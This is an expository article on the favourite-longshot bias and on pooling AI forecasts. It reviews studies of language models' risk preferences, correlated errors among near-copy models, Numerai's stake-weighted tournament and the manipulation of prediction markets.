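In 1965 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that bettors enjoy risk and accept poor value to get it. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2018), in *The Favorite-Longshot Midas*, fitted this theory to 238,297 starts at 30 American tracks, where a one-dollar bet returned 85 cents on average at odds of 1/1 and 63 cents at 30/1. If a taste for risk alone explained those returns, the typical bettor would have to value a 50% chance of $123 as highly as $100 for certain, whereas a risk-neutral bettor would need the prize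 to be $200.

The newest language models mostly behave like the risk-neutral bettor. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sum for certain, and varied the certain sum to find the point where each model switched to it. On their scale, a risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers think that newer models simply calculate the gamble's expected value and pick the larger number. But Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the choice was presented. Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused.

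Other studies also find that models are cautious rather than risk-seeking. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments. All twelve were risk averse, to degrees that differed by company. They had to answer with a single token and no visible reasoning, which may be why they looked less risk neutral than the newest models in the token experiment. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared 29 models with 547 people and found the models slightly more risk averse. The same was true of two older OpenAI models that Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, asked to predict the lottery choices of people in four cities.

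A cautious bettor accepts a lower return on favourites in exchange for safety, so a pool of cautious models would tend to overprice favourites. An operator can change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

These experiments mostly test single choices, and models can behave very differently when they bet repeatedly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models bet either a fixed $10 per round or an amount they chose between $5 and $100. Letting the models choose raised their bankruptcy rates from 0–3.1% to 5–72%. After a single loss, the models that chose their bets raised the share of their balance at risk by 58%. Fish and colleagues also found that a model's answers to lottery questions did not predict how risky its advice was on real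 dilemmas. A model that calculates expected values in a test may therefore still bet recklessly in a long tournament.

Even perfectly risk-neutral models would not make the pool unbiased, because its price could still differ from their average belief, as Manski showed.

### Overrated small chances

The racetrack evidence favours a different explanation for the bias among humans, which is that bettors treat a small chance as larger than it is. Green and colleagues fitted this theory to their data and estimated that the typical bettor treated a 1% chance as 1.9%.

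The risk experiments above give little evidence about whether AI bettors make this mistake. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, and they note that such a test would not show how people treat small probabilities. Fish and colleagues included a 1% chance of $10 million and a 1% chance of $1 billion, but their score averages these with three lotteries that offer $1,000 at better odds. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choices under risk, often predicts models' choices. But much of the variation depended on the wording of the scenario, and Payne focuses on the human tendency to take more risk to avoid a loss, which is different from misjudging a 1% chance.

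Indirect evidence suggests that models could overrate longshots. Some of the older models in earlier experiments gave events a higher probability than their frequency justified, and a forecaster that does this will buy too many cheap "yes" bets. In the World Cup trial, Ding and colleagues found that all the models' profits came from bets that agreed with the market. Bets against the market won between 21% and 40% of the time and lost money for every model except Grok, which made only five such bets. A pool of these models would have put too much money on underdogs. But favourites did unusually well in that tournament, and 104 matches are too few to show whether the models were biased or unlucky.

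This cause could therefore still apply to AI bettors. In people it seems to be a general quirk of perception, whereas in models it would depend on their training and prompts, and could change with the next version.

### Private information and simultaneous bets

A longshot bias can arise when bettors are rational and risk neutral and correctly judge the quality of their own information. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) assumes that each bettor has a private signal about the outcome and that everyone bets at the same time, so nobody can use the information in the others' bets.

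Suppose an event has an even chance beforehand, and each of five bettors gets an independent signal that is right with probability s. Each bets one unit on the outcome that its signal favours. Four back "yes" and one backs "no", so the pool's price is 0.80. Somebody who saw all five bets would use Bayes' rule. The "no" signal cancels one of the four "yes" signals, which leaves three, and each of those multiplies the odds by s/(1 − s):

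odds of "yes" = (s/(1 − s))³

If each signal is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1 and the true probability is 64/65, or about 0.985, so the pool badly underrates the favourite. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the odds are 1.83 to 1 and the true probability is about 0.65, so the pool overrates the favourite. The price is correct only if the signals are right about 61% of the time.

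The price depends on the share of bets on each outcome, while the true probability depends on how many bets there are and how informative each one is. In the table, 80% of the bets are always on "yes" and only the number of bettors changes.

| Each signal is right | Pool price | True probability, 5 bettors | True probability, 10 bettors | True probability, 20 bettors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
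| 60% of the time | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.985 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

When there are few bettors or their signals are weak, the favourite is often the favourite by luck, and the bias reverses. Lotteries are the extreme case, because ticket buyers know nothing about the draw. The most popular numbers pay the least, since more winners share the prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two racetrack studies that confirm a related prediction, that the bias shrinks or reverses when there are few bettors.

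The reversal also depends on indivisible bets. A bettor with no information who can split its stake will put half on each side, so chance no longer decides which side it backs. The standard bias remains even when stakes can be split. If two bettors have signals that are each right 80% of the time, each one's best strategy is to put about 86% of its stake on the outcome its signal favours. When both signals agree, the pool's price is therefore about 0.86, while the true probability is 0.94.

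*Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (2008) explains that the longshot bias persists because racetrack bettors cannot change their bets after seeing the final odds. If they could, rational bettors would keep moving money until the bias disappeared. An operator who collects all AI bets at once puts the AI systems in the same position, while letting them trade in rounds gives them a chance to learn from each other.

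In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied 1,772 markets. In each one, three AI traders had private information that, taken together, settled a yes-or-no question. They took turns trading with a program that adjusted the price after every trade. A market that used all the information would have priced the correct answer at almost 1.

| Difficulty of working out what the others know | Median price of the correct answer |
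|---|---|
| Easy and medium | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

In the hard markets, all the evidence together made the correct answer certain, but its median price was only 0.73. The AI traders had learned something from the price, but not enough. More rounds of trading did not help, nor did letting the traders message each other or telling them which conditions had worked in earlier markets. Galanis then ran 576 markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models did better at the three easier levels but not at the hardest, where they left the price near 0.5 in cases where older models had often been confidently wrong. People have a similar limit and rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

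Averaging the bettors' stated probabilities gives a more cautious forecast than the pool, as in the Strasbourg experiment. The average is 0.68 with the strong signals and 0.53 with the weak ones. It never overrates the favourite in this model, but it always treats separate pieces of evidence as repetitions of one piece.

Bets often repeat the same evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen allow for this by letting bettors' signals describe shared evidence that may itself be misleading. Suppose each bettor reads the same news report and understands it correctly 80% of the time, and the report is right 70% of the time. Four bets out of five on "yes" then imply a true probability of 0.69, so the pool's 0.80 is too high. AI forecasters that search the same internet are probably closer to this case than to five independent observers. The trading agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in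 LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tended to fail together on hard questions.

### A minority of badly informed bettors

The bias can also arise without private information if some bettors are bad at estimating probabilities. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, fitted a model with two groups of bettors to horse-racing data. In the fitted model, about 70% of bettors have almost correct beliefs and the other 30% have widely scattered ones. The model explained the odds better than a love of risk or prospect theory did.

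A minority of bettors can overprice a longshot because it takes few bets to raise its price. Suppose an event has a 2% chance and the betting pool is 100 units. Bettors who know the true chance hold 70 units, and bettors whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 10% hold the other 30. The price settles at 7.5%, because a quarter of the uninformed money, or 7.5 units, belongs to people who think the event is likelier than that, and everyone else bets against it. The stake-weighted average of the same beliefs is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%, so the betting rule accounts for 4.6 of the 5.5 percentage points of error.

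Gandhi and Serrano-Padial also compared ordinary races with maiden races, in which the horses have no racing history. The bias was much stronger in the maiden races. They explain this with the same two groups of bettors, whose beliefs vary more when they have less information. A fixed taste for risk can't easily explain why the bias would differ between races at the same track on the same day.

Nothing in this explanation is specific to people. An open pool of AI forecasters will probably include some poor ones, as the Metaculus tournaments do, and their estimates will probably vary most on obscure questions. Informed forecasters could correct the price by staking more. If they had 700 units instead of 70, the price would fall from 7.5% to 2.9%.

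In 1953 Rufus Isaacs pointed out that a single informed bettor stops before the price is right, because each extra unit reduces the payout on the units that bettor has already bet. Suppose others have bet 10 units on "yes" and 40 on "no", and "no" has a 90% chance. Competing informed bettors would add 50 units to "no", which brings the price of "yes" to the correct 10%. A bettor with no competition makes the most money by adding only 20, so the price falls only to about 14%. A company that runs the only strong model in a pool would have the same incentive.

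### Misleading odds and the operator's cut

Green and colleagues attribute the longshot bias to the racetracks. Before betting opens, a track prints its own odds for each horse on the race card. These "morning lines" have no effect on payouts, but they influence people who know little about the horses. Horses with morning-line odds of 1/1 won nearly two-thirds of their races, although those odds imply a win rate of about half. Of 7,869 horses at 30/1, only 83 won, which is 1.1% instead of the roughly 3% the odds imply.

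In their model, bettors at the track trust the morning-line odds and bet accordingly, which overprices the longshots. Better-informed bettors elsewhere, who get part of their stakes back as a rebate, then bet on the underpriced favourites just before the race. In a separate sample of 1,362 races, the odds on favourites and longshots stayed near the morning lines until about 15 minutes before the start, then moved apart. The informed bettors stop when the track's cut leaves them no profit, so part of the bias remains.

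The model predicted the returns on longshots and favourites more closely than theories that bettors love risk or misjudge the chances, although Green and colleagues did not tune it to the final odds. Tracks with less accurate morning lines also had a stronger bias, and some tracks had no bias. Busche and Hall's finding of no bias in Hong Kong fits the model, since race cards there print no morning lines. The evidence that the printed odds are misleading is strong, but the claim that tracks mislead on purpose, to earn their cut from the informed bettors, is an inference. Track oddsmakers say they are trying to predict how the public will bet.

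Any number that the operator shows to all the AI forecasters, such as a starting price or a market price, is the equivalent of a morning line. GPT-4.5's forecasts closely matched the market prices it had received, which suggests that some models would follow such a number. In Galanis's markets, the starting price had no effect on average but mattered in the hardest ones, where the traders could work out the least on their own.

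The cut matters even if nobody is misled. In the example of the event with a 2% chance, a bet against it has an expected return of

(1 − t) × 0.98/(1 − P)

per unit, where P is the price and t is the operator's cut. With no cut, the bet is profitable whenever the price is above 2%. With a 5% cut, it is profitable only above 6.9%, so informed forecasters have no reason to correct any price between 2% and 6.9%. At a racetrack that keeps 18%, the limit is almost 20%. The people who overrate the event still bet, because by their own estimates they expect a profit. A company that runs a pool to get good forecasts does not need a cut and can remove this cause entirely.

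### Event markets where programs trade

Kalshi and Polymarket offer some evidence on what happens when automated traders take part in event markets, since both let programs trade alongside people. Traders on both buy contracts from each other that pay $1 if an event happens, rather than betting into a parimutuel pool.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, published the first systematic study of Kalshi's prices and found a clear longshot bias. A January 2026 version uses 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

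These losses look large because they are percentages of very low prices. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all prices implies that a contract priced at 5 cents wins about 3.4% of the time and one at 95 cents about 96.5%, so the price is off by only about 1.5 percentage points at either end.

The bias appeared in all five groups when the researchers sorted contracts by trading volume, so heavier trading did not remove it. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, and Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that such biases will keep declining.

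The Kalshi study also helps separate the causes, because its data record who offered each trade and who accepted it. People who accepted offers lost 31% on the average contract, and people who made them lost 10%. In the researchers' model, disagreement explains that gap, since the traders with the most extreme beliefs accept a bad price to be sure of a trade. But disagreement can't explain why the people who made the offers also lost money on longshots. The model reproduces those losses only if traders also slightly overrate small chances. One of these two causes would persist among AI traders, but the other might not.

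Fees can also create the appearance of a longshot bias. For most of the period, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 7% of P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price. That is 6.7% of the price of a 5-cent contract but 0.4% of the price of a 95-cent one, so longshots would return less after fees even if every price were right. According to Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, fees that are equal on both sides of a contract don't bias its price.

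The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could be zero. The result also depends on how the contracts are counted.

| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
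|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Each contract | −6.3% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped | +4.1% |

An election with a separate contract for each candidate counts many times in the second row and once in the third. The sign changes because longshots do worse in events with many contracts. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports. It was also present among experienced accounts and in markets without fees. Accounts that habitually bought longshots lost no more per dollar than other longshot buyers, which is evidence against the idea that a fixed group of enthusiasts causes the bias.

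Sometimes the bias reverses. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) covers contracts on daily peak temperatures in ten cities. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about ten percentage points, while longshots were never overpriced by more than about one point. The cause is uncertain, but traders who rely on the same weather forecasts and trust them too much would produce this pattern, as in the example of the shared news report. On Kalshi, climate and weather contracts had the usual bias.

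These studies show that letting programs trade has not been enough to remove the bias. None of them separates programs from people, so we can't tell from them what a market of AI traders alone would do.

### Which causes should survive

The causes affect a betting pool and a stake-weighted average of stated probabilities differently.

| Cause | Price of an AI betting pool | Stake-weighted average of AI forecasts |
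|---|---|---|
| Love of long odds | Should vanish | Should vanish |
| Overrating small chances | Depends on the models | Depends on the models |
| Private information, simultaneous bets | Survives, but can reverse | Survives and does not reverse |
| Badly informed minority | Survives | Survives, but much smaller |
| Misleading starting odds | Survives if forecasters trust them | Survives if forecasters trust them |
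| Operator's cut | Survives if there is a cut | No direct effect |

A preference for long odds is the cause most likely to disappear, although the gambling experiments suggest it could persist in models that choose their own bets over many rounds. The structural causes don't depend on who is betting, but an operator can weaken most of them by taking no cut, showing no starting price and excluding forecasters with poor records. Private information is harder to correct for, because the operator can't see how much of each forecaster's evidence is new.

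The direction of the remaining error would also vary. Many AI forecasters with separate, reliable evidence would leave the favourite underpriced, as at American racetracks. A few forecasters with weak evidence, or many that rely on the same misleading source, could leave it overpriced.

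## Near-copies, concentrated stakes and strategic bets

Running an AI forecaster ten times costs little more than building it once, so a pool of many AI forecasters may contain only a few different ones. Take the forecasters at 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40 again, and suppose that they are five distinct models and that six copies of the first one enter the pool. The equally weighted average of the ten forecasts is

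(6 × 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.60 + 0.40)/10 = 0.775

This is the same result as when the forecaster at 0.90 held 60% of the stakes. Counting every copy is a hidden form of stake weighting, in which the stake is the number of copies and costs almost nothing. Giving each distinct model the same weight brings the average back to 0.65. Taking the median of all ten forecasts doesn't help, because six of them are 0.90 and so the median is too.

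Explicit stakes handle copies better, but not perfectly. Under the original weighted-score rule, copies that share one stake have no more weight than a single forecaster, but each copy can bring its own. Luo and colleagues' rule partly discounts copies, because a forecaster's best stake grows with its expected advantage over the others, and a copy has no advantage over the other copies. Suppose six copies forecast 0.90, one rival forecasts 0.40, and each treats its own probability as correct. If all of them choose their best stakes, each copy stakes about 0.36 times as much as the rival. The copies together then have 68% of the weight, compared with 86% if every forecaster counted equally and 50% if each model did.

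### How many forecasters a pool is worth

Forecasters don't have to be identical to cause this problem. Suppose that n forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance s², and that any two of them have errors with a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of independent forecasters would have a variance of s² divided by their number. The pool is therefore as good as this many independent forecasters:

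n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with an error correlation r of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Adding more barely helps, because this effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Several studies have measured r for language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on quiz questions about common misconceptions, and also compared four small models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of AI judges that labelled about 1,000 items. The study closest to real forecasting, Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), collected probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions.

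| Pool | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten forecasters as similar as the four small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Nine AI judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The market of Llama copies was between 66% and 70% accurate whether it had 5 copies or 40, while one copy working alone was right 70% of the time. The researchers trace much of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. In one family of open models, this step raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

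For probability forecasts like Spiro's, the effective number understates the value of a pool, because part of every forecaster's error comes from chance in the outcome. Suppose that each event in a set has a true probability of 0.5, and that ten forecasters' estimates of it have independent errors of about 0.1. The outcome is the same for all ten, so their errors against it have a correlation of 0.96, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.04. Yet averaging their forecasts removes 90% of the avoidable squared error. Some of the questions Spiro's models answered had outcomes that were probably in their training data, but the correlation was almost the same (0.78) without them.

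Repeated runs of a newer model show a similarly small gain. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with news search, which cut its Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs' errors had been independent, averaging would have cut the score by 90%. The score fell by 9.3% when the researchers also asked the forecaster related questions, such as the chance of the opposite outcome, and trained a small model to reconcile the answers using the reasoning behind them. Extra runs may therefore help more on related questions than on the same question.

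In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate weights and prices from pictures. Combining one fixed answer from each model generally did at least as well as combining many varied answers from a single model.

### Which models to sample

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which models to use when limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. All five received evidence from the same kind of research program, and each answered every question three times.

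Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways to split five samples among five models with at most three samples from any one model. On their scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best split used two samples from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. They then removed each model in turn and found the best split among the remaining four.

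| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 |

Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The forecasts from GPT-5 and Gemini were so similar that either model could replace the other.

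Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 splits using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so its score will be partly luck. They report no confidence intervals. The measure of loss also can't be negative, so luck alone would make every model in the winning split look at least slightly useful. The result that Grok mattered most is plausible, but it needs a test on new questions.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally accurate. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The weights that minimise the error variance are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, so C gets nearly as much weight as the other two together. Equal weights reduce the variance to 0.756 of a single model's, and the optimal weights reduce it only slightly further, to 0.737. Counting each model once, with equal weight, therefore gets most of the benefit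 and doesn't require estimating the correlations.

Counting models requires deciding which forecasters are distinct, and names are an imperfect guide. Two companies may fine-tune the same open model, and successive versions of one company's model may make similar mistakes. Another option is to group forecasters by how similar their past errors are. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) did this with 58 models that forecast COVID-19 cases. One of its 20 groups contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86, making them equivalent to about 1.15 independent models.

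### Forecasts that repeat a market price

Different models can also become near-copies when their prompts include the same market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models repeated the market prices when ForecastBench included them in its prompts. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price.

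Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, so most entrants would have scored better by copying it. Dominus compared the benchmark's own models with and without access to the price, on an index that gives 50 points to a constant forecast of 50%. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

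It is harder to tell whether the best systems copy the market price. Dominus found that one highly ranked anonymous entry was within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. But a good forecaster should often agree with a good market, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts. Good Judgment complains that nobody has investigated whether the leading systems forecast independently. Some AI systems seem to add information to market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a system using market prices had a Brier score of 0.075 on an earlier set of ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.096 for the price alone and 0.109 for the best earlier AI forecaster.

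Copied prices distort a pool even when the price is good. Suppose the market price is 0.50, four forecasters repeat it, and a fifth has found news that justifies 0.80. The equally weighted average is 0.56. If the operator then averages this with the market price, the result is 0.53, and the fifth forecast has a weight of only one tenth. The six inputs contain only two distinct forecasts. Withholding the price from the forecasters and adding it once at the end would avoid this, although a system with a search tool may look the price up anyway.

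### How stakes become concentrated

A pool also loses diversity when one forecaster holds most of the stakes. If the weights are w₁ to wₙ and the forecasters are equally accurate, the effective number becomes

1/(r + (1 − r) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

With five equal stakes the squared weights sum to 0.20, and with stakes of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 they sum to 0.40.

| Error correlation | Effective number, equal stakes | Effective number, one stake of 60% |
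|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Concentrating the stakes halves the value of five independent forecasters but does almost no harm among near-copies, which had little diversity to lose. With AI forecasters, it therefore matters more whether the large stake belongs to a good forecaster than how concentrated the stakes are.

A forecaster can have a large stake because it has won or because its owner supplied the money. Winnings reflect skill only after many questions. In a market of Kelly bettors, wealth depends on total log scores. A forecaster that is better by d per question gains a lead of n × d over n questions, while luck contributes about 0.3 × √n, using the 0.3 per question assumed earlier. The two are equal after (0.3/d)² questions, which is 36 for an advantage of 0.05, 225 for 0.02 and 900 for 0.01. At that point, the better forecaster is ahead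 only about 84% of the time. Metaculus's spring tournament, with 297 scored questions, would be too short to reward an advantage of 0.01 reliably.

The Llama traders in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* each started with $100 and carried their winnings and losses across 50 questions, so the accurate ones could bet more later. Their market still did no better than a single copy, because near-copies differ so little in skill that giving past winners more to bet barely helps.

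The money an owner stakes need not reflect the forecaster's past accuracy. Suppose a new forecaster adds 300 units to a pool of 100, which gives it 75% of the weight on its first question. If its squared error is 0.01 higher than the others' on average, and every forecaster stakes all its money on each question under the weighted-score rule, its weight takes about 110 questions to fall to one half.

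### Numerai

Numerai, a hedge fund that trades shares around the world, uses stake weighting to combine forecasts. According to Numerai's *FAQ*, participants build their own models and submit a file with one number per share, without revealing their code. Numerai disguises the data so that they can't tell which share is which. Participants who want to influence the fund lock up NMR, the company's crypto token, as a stake on their own submissions. According to Numerai's *Definitions*, the fund trades on the stake-weighted average of the submissions. A model without a stake gets a score but has no weight in the average.

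Numerai's *Staking* sets out how much a stake earns. For rounds that opened from November 6, 2026, the return is

8 × correlation score + 32 × contribution score

over a scoring period of 60 days, limited to between −100% and +200% of the stake. A model with a correlation score of 0.01 and a contribution score of 0.005 would earn 24%. Numerai destroys the tokens that losing models forfeit, and it pays the winners itself. The gains and losses therefore don't have to balance, unlike those of the weighted-score mechanism.

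The contribution score deals with near-copies. Numerai removes from each submission the part that the combined forecast already contains, then measures how well the remainder matches the shares' later returns. With standardised numbers this is roughly

a − ρ × b

where a is the submission's correlation with the returns, b is the combined forecast's, and ρ is the correlation between the two forecasts. Suppose a and b are both 0.02. A submission that closely resembles the pool, with ρ = 0.95, contributes 0.001, while one with ρ = 0.5 contributes 0.01, ten times as much. An exact copy of the pool contributes nothing.

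This affects what participants earn, but their weight still depends on how much they stake. Participants may submit predictions that they bought from others or downloaded from Numerai's own benchmark models, so several stakes can back nearly the same forecast. Low earnings give these participants a reason to withdraw their stakes but don't force them to.

Stakes can become concentrated in both ways at Numerai, where participants can have their winnings added to later stakes automatically and can buy NMR on an exchange. One participant objected in *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath*, a forum discussion, that stakes mix up the best weight for a model with how much its owner can invest. Numerai defends stakes as a sign of good faith and acknowledges that random submissions sometimes score well by luck.

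Numerai's *Using the SWMM for MMC*, an announcement about payouts, reports that the stake-weighted combination has a higher correlation with returns than the equally weighted one in all the company's tournaments. In February 2025, Numerai changed two tournaments to measure contribution against the stake-weighted combination. This is the most direct evidence from a working system that stakes can beat equal weights, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the gap. Equal weighting is also a weak baseline in an open contest, as the results for the full field of Metaculus bots showed.

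A harder test for stake weighting would compare it with an equally weighted average of submissions that meet a minimum stake. Numerai also calculates such an average in its Signals tournament, using submissions with at least 10 NMR staked. If that average did as well as the stake-weighted one, the size of a stake would add nothing to knowing that someone staked at least the minimum. Numerai's results can't show whether stakes improve the calibration of probabilities, because the forecasts are rankings of shares.

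According to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026), AI agents as well as people can now do the research, submit predictions and place stakes in the contest. If many agents start from the same language model and published instructions, the contribution score will matter more.

### Bets placed to move the forecast

Some participants may care more about influencing the combined forecast than about their winnings. A company might want investors to think that its product will launch on time. With equal weights, such a participant can move the forecast just by adding accounts. If the five forecasters in the example average 0.65 and the company adds two accounts that forecast 1, the average becomes 5.25/7 = 0.75.

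Under stake weighting the company has to risk money, but perhaps not much. Suppose the five forecasters stake 20 units each. A sixth participant who forecasts 1 needs a stake of

100 × (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.75) = 40

to move the combined probability to 0.75. If the true probability is 0.65, the weighted-score rule costs it about 2.8 units per question on average, and 15.8 if the event does not happen. A company that values the ten points more than that will pay, and the forecasters who stake their money at the same time can't respond.

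Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulators can make market prices more accurate because other traders respond to them. Their model adds a trader who wants the price to be near some target to a market of informed and uninformed traders. The others don't know the target, but they know its average value and allow for it, so the average target has no effect on the price. The manipulator still adds unpredictable buying and selling, which informed traders can profit from. For example, if a manipulator pushes a contract worth 0.65 up to 0.75, a "no" share costs 0.25 and is worth 0.35, an expected profit of 40%. Larger and less predictable manipulation makes information more profitable, so more traders pay to acquire it, and the price can become more accurate on average than without the manipulator.

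The argument depends on traders who expect manipulation, can see the price, have money to bet and can find out more about the question. Laboratory evidence mostly supports the argument. In the experiments Oprea, Porter and colleagues report in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, traders with an interest in what onlookers believed tried to move prices. But according to Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post that defends the 2009 theory, laboratory experiments confirm that manipulators fail to make prices less accurate.

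Real markets are easier to move. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or a duplicate on another site were harder to move. A follow-up in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the five-point change may have lasted because the new price still looked plausible.

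This shows that the protection against manipulation is weak when nobody expects it or few people are watching, which is probably normal for a pool that covers thousands of minor questions. It does not refute Hanson and Oprea, whose traders know that someone may be manipulating the price.

Markets of AI traders can resist some hostile participants. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested groups of ten Llama agents in which some were told to bet against the truth. With nine hostile agents, the market was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the agents debated instead. With only one hostile agent, debate did better, at 74.0% to the market's 67.6%. Hostile agents had to spend more in the market as they pushed the price further, but could make misleading arguments in a debate without spending anything.

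Copying makes manipulation more dangerous. Suppose somebody moves a thinly traded market by five points and several AI forecasters read its price. The forecasters that copy the price also shift by five points, and the operator sees what looks like independent agreement. With one bet, the manipulator has changed several forecasts, including some in pools where it has no stake.

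## Correcting the combined probability

The operator of a pool can correct the combined probability before publishing it. If events that the pool puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, the operator can report 80% instead. This correction removes any consistent error, whichever weights produced it, so the choice of weights matters less for calibration once the operator has enough results to learn the correction.

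Correcting the combined probability cannot restore information that the pool has lost. For example, a parimutuel price can stay the same when one bettor's forecast changes, and no formula applied to the price can recover that change.

### Why an average is too cautious

A weighted average of forecasts can need correcting even when each forecast is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself.

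Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and two forecasters each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster reports 0.80 if its signal favours the event and 0.20 if it does not, so both are calibrated. If the signals are independent and both favour the event, each multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (about 0.94).

| Forecasts | How often | Average | True probability |
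|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.80 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One 0.80, one 0.20 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.20 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The average has a Brier score of 0.131, better than either forecaster's 0.160, but its ECE is 0.096, while each forecaster's is zero. Replacing averages of 0.80 with 0.94 and 0.20 with 0.06 lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.118.

If the two forecasters are copies that received the same signal, they always agree, and when both forecast 0.80 the event happens 80% of the time, so their average needs no correction.

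The general result follows from the identity that explains why a pool beats its average member. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome y equals the forecast's own variance. For a weighted average P of calibrated forecasts, this gives

covariance of P and y = variance of P + average squared distance of the forecasts from P

P can be calibrated only if its covariance with the outcome equals its variance. This requires the last term, the disagreement, to be zero, which happens only if the forecasters never disagree. In the example, the covariance of 0.09 is the sum of the average's variance, 0.0612, and the disagreement, 0.0288. Disagreement makes the average more accurate than its members, but it also makes the average underconfident.

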